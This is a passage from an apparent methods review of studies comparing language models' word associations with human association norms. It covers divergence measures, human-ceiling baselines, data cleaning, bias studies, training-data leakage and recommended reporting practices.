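Every tenfold cut in the floor adds another 1.8 bits, even though the responses from Qwen and the people stay the same. Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this problem because it compares each distribution with the average of the two, which is above zero for any word that either Qwen or the people gave.

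The direction of the KL divergence also matters. The divergence from Qwen to people needs no probability floor, because people also gave Qwen's only answer. It is small because this direction penalizes a model only slightly for leaving out human answers.

None of these distances measures variety. Llama 3.1 8B gave four different answers to "beach", but only 31% of its responses were "sand". If people's other answers were evenly spread, Llama's total variation distance from people is at least 0.63, which is larger than Qwen's, even though Qwen gave only one answer.

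### What does a KL divergence of 11 mean?

Xiao and colleagues report an average KL divergence from people to the model of 11.09 for GPT-4o and 12.46 for Llama 3.1 70B. They give the formula, but not the base of the logarithm or how they handled zero probabilities.

The researchers must have used a very small floor for the probability of words that a model never gave, because the average cue scored above 8.2 bits. Each cue had at most 100 trials with three responses each, so any word a model gave made up at least 1/300 of its answers, and the logarithm for that word can't exceed $\log_2 300$, or 8.2 bits. If the researchers had skipped the words that a model never gave, no cue could have scored above 8.2 bits.

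Without knowing the floor, we can't tell how much the models missed. Suppose the figures are in bits, each missed word made up 0.5% of people's answers, and the words that both people and the model gave add little to the score. GPT-4o's score would then mean it missed about 59% of people's answers if the floor was $10^{-8}$, but only 34% if it was $10^{-12}$. For Llama, the shares would be 66% and 39%.

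The ranking of the two models is more trustworthy than their scores, assuming both had the same floor. But GPT-4o ran at a higher temperature, so the difference may be due more to the settings than to the models. Rodriguez and colleagues note that the data are not public, so outsiders can't recalculate the figures.

Replacing zeros does less harm when researchers check how much it affects the results. Parikh scored how unlikely each model's answers were among the answers of all the other models, and added one to every count so that an answer no other model gave would not get an infinite score. Repeating the scoring with 0.1, 0.5 and 2 barely changed the rankings of the 105 models, with rank correlations of at least 0.998.

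### How far apart are two groups of people?

A realistic target for the distance between a model's distribution and a human one is the distance between two groups of people of the same size, rather than zero. This target is called the human ceiling, and researchers can estimate it by randomly splitting a human sample in half.

For "beach", a split gives two groups of 50. A word that only one person gave ends up in one half and is missing from the other, which alone adds 0.01 to the total variation and 0.01 bits to the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The published counts don't show how people's 53 other answers divide among the 29 words, but the expected distances turn out much the same for every possible division:

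| Distance for "beach" | Two groups of 50 people | 50 people and 50 runs of Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| KL, floor of $10^{-10}$ | 7 to 8 bits | 14 to 15 bits |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.28 to 0.29 bits | 0.34 bits |
| Total variation | 0.33 to 0.39 | 0.53 |

A model that always answers "sand" is only slightly further from a group of people than another group of people is, as measured by Jensen–Shannon, because the samples are small. With thousands of people in each group, the distance between the human groups would shrink towards zero, while Qwen's distance from them would stay near 0.34. With 50 people in each group, random differences in the rare words obscure most of what the measure is meant to detect.

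A different distance avoids this bias. The sum of squared differences between the two distributions can be rewritten as three chances of a match:

$$\sum_i (P(i)-Q(i))^2 = \Pr(\text{two people match}) + \Pr(\text{two runs match}) - 2\Pr(\text{a person and a run match})$$

Counting only pairs of different people and pairs of different runs gives an unbiased estimate of each chance of a match at any sample size. The distance between two groups of people is then zero on average. In the comparison with Qwen, two people give the same word 22% to 28% of the time, two runs 100% of the time, and a person and a run 47% of the time, so the distance is 0.28 to 0.34. However, rare words hardly affect this distance, so it mostly shows whether the common answers agree.

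Parikh's census shows how a baseline can change how a result is interpreted. Parikh compared the July and autumn answers of 41 models to 31 prompts to see whether they had drifted over about three months. The average Jensen–Shannon divergence was 0.031 bits, but two random halves of the same runs differed by 0.028 bits, so there was almost no sign of drift.

The typicality scores of Rodriguez and colleagues need a similar correction. They scored each answer by how many people gave it, and people averaged 1.67. But those people were scored against their own answers. A word that $k$ of 100 people gave has a strength of $k/100$, while any one of those people shares it with only $k-1$ of the other 99. Leaving out each person's own answer lowers the average strength by

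$$\frac{1-\sum_i P(i)^2}{99}$$

For a cue with average figures, this is about 0.009. The standard deviation of the strengths is about 0.043, so the human score falls by 0.21, to about 1.46. Mistral 7B scored 1.50 at temperature 1. On this estimate, its answers were about as typical as those of a second group of people, whereas the published figures suggest they were slightly less typical. Mistral 7B still gave far fewer different responses, so it remains the case that no setting matched people on both measures.

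Comparisons between languages also give an idea of how much human groups differ. Aeschbach and colleagues cut five Small World of Words datasets to 5,877 cues and 55 people per cue before comparing their networks. The German network had the fewest links (242,330), 22% fewer than the English network, which had the most (311,682). The networks in the LLM World of Words were built differently, but the gaps there between people and Mistral or Claude 3.5 Haiku are far larger.

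Human norms also depend on who took part. Parikh compared the models' answers with norms collected around 2004, in which American undergraduates named members of categories. The most common answer was more dominant among models than among students in 18 of 20 categories, and on average it made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students'. The country category was an exception. Two thirds of the students named the United States, which the models named twice in 820 answers. Students elsewhere would presumably have named their own country, so this difference reflects the choice of participants.

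### Which findings survive low variety?

A model that gives few different answers per cue can still be useful for some purposes. Xiao and colleagues tested this by using associations from people, GPT-4o and Llama to predict other psychological data.

To measure relatedness, they linked cues to responses in a network and simulated random walks along the links. Two words count as closely related if walks from them tend to reach the same words. They then correlated these scores with people's direct ratings of word pairs in three published datasets (MEN, MTurk-771 and SimLex-999).

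They also counted how often each word appeared as a response to any cue, and correlated this count with reaction times in three tasks. People judge whether a string of letters is a word (lexical decision), read a word aloud (naming), or judge whether a word is concrete or abstract (semantic decision).

| Correlation with | People's associations | GPT-4o's | Llama 3.1 70B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings in MEN | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
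| Ratings in MTurk-771 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Ratings in SimLex-999 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Lexical decision times | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Naming times | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Semantic decision times | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.25 |

GPT-4o's associations predicted the ratings as well as people's did, despite having about a seventh of the variety, but they were much worse at predicting reaction times. In lexical decision, people's associations accounted for 29% of the variation in reaction times and GPT-4o's for 15%, based on squared correlations.

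Low variety could explain this pattern. A cue's few strongest associates probably show most of what it is related to, and a repetitive model still gives those. The response counts depend more on weaker associations, because many words are rarely anyone's strongest association with anything. But the models also favoured different words from people. "Computer", for example, was more prominent in their answers, and only 54 of GPT-4o's 100 most frequent responses were in the human top 100. Xiao and colleagues didn't separate the effect of these preferences from that of low variety. One way to do so would be to reduce the variety of the human answers until they were as repetitive as GPT-4o's and see how far the correlation fell.

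Some tests are so easy that they can't reveal any effect of variety. To validate the LLM World of Words, Abramski and colleagues simulated priming, in which people recognise a word such as "nurse" faster after a related word such as "doctor". They activated one word in a network, let the activation spread along the links, and measured how much reached a target word. Across 50 targets, related words passed on more activation than unrelated ones in all four networks, with effect sizes of 0.870 for people, 0.869 for Llama, 0.866 for Haiku and 0.859 for Mistral.

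The largest possible effect size with 50 targets is 0.870 by the usual formula for this test. The human network reached that maximum and the others came very close, so the test can't rank them. Haiku did as well as the rest even though it had only about seven different associations per cue. The result shows that all the networks contain sensible links, but not that they are equally rich.

Findings about response variety are the least likely to carry over from people to models. For example, people tend to give fewer different responses to concrete cues than to abstract ones, which is called the concreteness effect. In the 2024 study by Abramski and colleagues, people's common responses to concrete cues were also stronger. Mistral's answers did not show the concreteness effect, though a very faint version appeared when it answered with the profiles of real participants.

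The evidence is limited to plots for one model at an unreported temperature. Mistral also gave few different responses to most cues, which limited how much concrete and abstract cues could differ in their number of responses. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models follow human trends in concreteness, but they measured how concrete the responses were, not how many different ones there were, so their finding does not contradict this evidence.

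### Model norms in research on bias

Researchers have begun to reuse the models' associations to study stereotypes. In their preprint, Abramski and colleagues presented this as a main use of the LLM World of Words.

*The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models*, from November 2026, uses the dataset to test whether abstract cues bring to mind more male-associated words. The researchers used 12 language models to score each response word's gender association by whether its embedding lies closer to words such as "man" or "woman". For each cue, they averaged the scores of the responses, weighting each word by how often it was given, and then correlated these averages with human ratings of how concrete the cues were.

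A negative correlation means that more abstract cues drew more male-associated responses. The mean correlation was −0.18 for both people and Haiku, −0.22 for Llama and −0.14 for Mistral. The researchers conclude that models show this bias as strongly as people do.

Haiku's lack of variety probably doesn't change the direction of the effect, because a weighted average depends mostly on the common answers. The comparison of strength is less reliable, because Haiku's average for a cue uses about seven different words and people's uses about a hundred. An average of fewer words varies more from cue to cue for reasons unrelated to concreteness, which pulls the correlation towards zero. Haiku could therefore have a steeper trend than people and still show the same correlation of −0.18. Comparing the slopes of the trends would largely avoid this problem.

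The paper's cleaning steps removed blanks and repeated cues, but it mentions none that would remove Mistral's frequent responses "input" and "output". It also lists the human responses in SWOW and in the LLM World of Words as separate sources, but the second set is the first with extra cleaning, so their close agreement is not a replication.

In other bias studies, a model's low variety could be mistaken for prejudice. If 60% of people's answers to a cue fit a stereotype and 40% go against it, a model that always gives the most common kind of answer will fit the stereotype every time, even if its associations are no more biased than people's.

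### What data cleaning removes

Cleaning affects people and models unequally. Besides dropping words missing from WordNet and one-off associations from their 2025 networks, Abramski and colleagues removed anything not connected to the main network. Together, these filters put Llama ahead of people and narrowed the gaps for the other two models:

| | Links before | Links after | Removed | Human links per model link, before | Human links per model link, after |
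|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,164,026 | 317,344 | 73% | – | – |
| Mistral 7B | 417,697 | 199,103 | 52% | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 770,458 | 546,866 | 29% | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 77,698 | 64,599 | 17% | 15 | 4.9 |

The paper reports only the filters' combined effect, but most of the lost human links were probably one-off associations between ordinary words, not links to words missing from WordNet. The human network lost about nine links for every word it lost. Aeschbach and colleagues note that 57% of the different responses in the English norm occur only once in the whole dataset, and such a word has only one link to lose. The models' answers and the code are public, so anyone could check this by applying the filters one at a time.

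Dropping answers that occur only once is reasonable in a study of shared associations but not in a study of variety. However, keeping them also keeps a model's nonsense answers.

Researchers have also started using language models to clean the human data. Aeschbach and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b to correct the 2.8% of German responses that had failed both a spelling check and a Wikipedia lookup. The model was right in 66% of test cases. If that rate held throughout, about 1% of all German responses ended up with the wrong spelling or the wrong word. This share is small, but unrecognised spellings are likely to be rare answers, and a model might replace an odd but genuine answer with a more predictable one. The team kept the raw responses and marked the model's corrections, so other researchers can undo them.

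### Could the models have learned the norms?

SWOW's English answers are free to download, so they may be in models' training data. A model that memorised them could give typical associations without having learned them from ordinary language. The same goes for the published relatedness ratings and reaction times, although Xiao and colleagues never asked the models for those directly.

Leakage of the human norms into training data would make a model's answers look more like people's, but not necessarily more varied. A model could have seen every human answer to "beach" and still say "sand" every time. Leakage is therefore unlikely to explain the low variety that most studies found, but it could explain a high typicality score. Mistral, at least, doesn't seem to have memorised the norms well, since "cat" was missing from its top ten responses to "dog".

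None of the large comparisons tested for leakage of human norms into the models' training data. The cleanest test uses human answers that no model could have seen, as De Deyne and colleagues did with newly collected data. The German norm was published in 2026, so models trained before then can't have learned from the published file. Researchers could check whether those models do worse in German than in English, after allowing for their weaker German. Model-made norms are also public, so future models may learn associations from earlier models' answers as well as from people's.

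### What should a study report?

Several of the uncertainties above exist only because a paper left out a setting or a rule. A study that compares a model's associations with people's should report at least the following:

- **The model's exact version**, any quantisation, and the dates of the runs. "GPT-4o" alone covers several versions.
- **Temperature and truncation**, and whether they took effect. When Parikh requested temperature 0, 47 of the 105 models showed no drop in variety.
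- **Whether the model reasoned before answering.** Parikh tested 25 models that allow users to switch reasoning off. With it on, 22 of them gave more conventional answers.
- **The full prompt**, including any example. "Name a gemstone" drew "diamond" 30% of the time in Parikh's census, but when 44 of the models were asked for "a precious stone", the share was 88%.
- **The number of runs planned, completed and valid.** Parikh planned 80,640, completed 78,708 and got 78,348 valid answers. If a model fails more often on some cues than others, dropping the failures can distort the comparison.
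- **Every cleaning rule**, with the main results before and after it.
- **For any distance**, the direction, the base of the logarithm, the treatment of zeros, and the distance between two human samples of the same size.

Publishing the raw answers matters most because it lets other researchers try a different floor, filter or distance measure without running the model again. If a closed model's developer has withdrawn it, those answers may be the only way to check the result.
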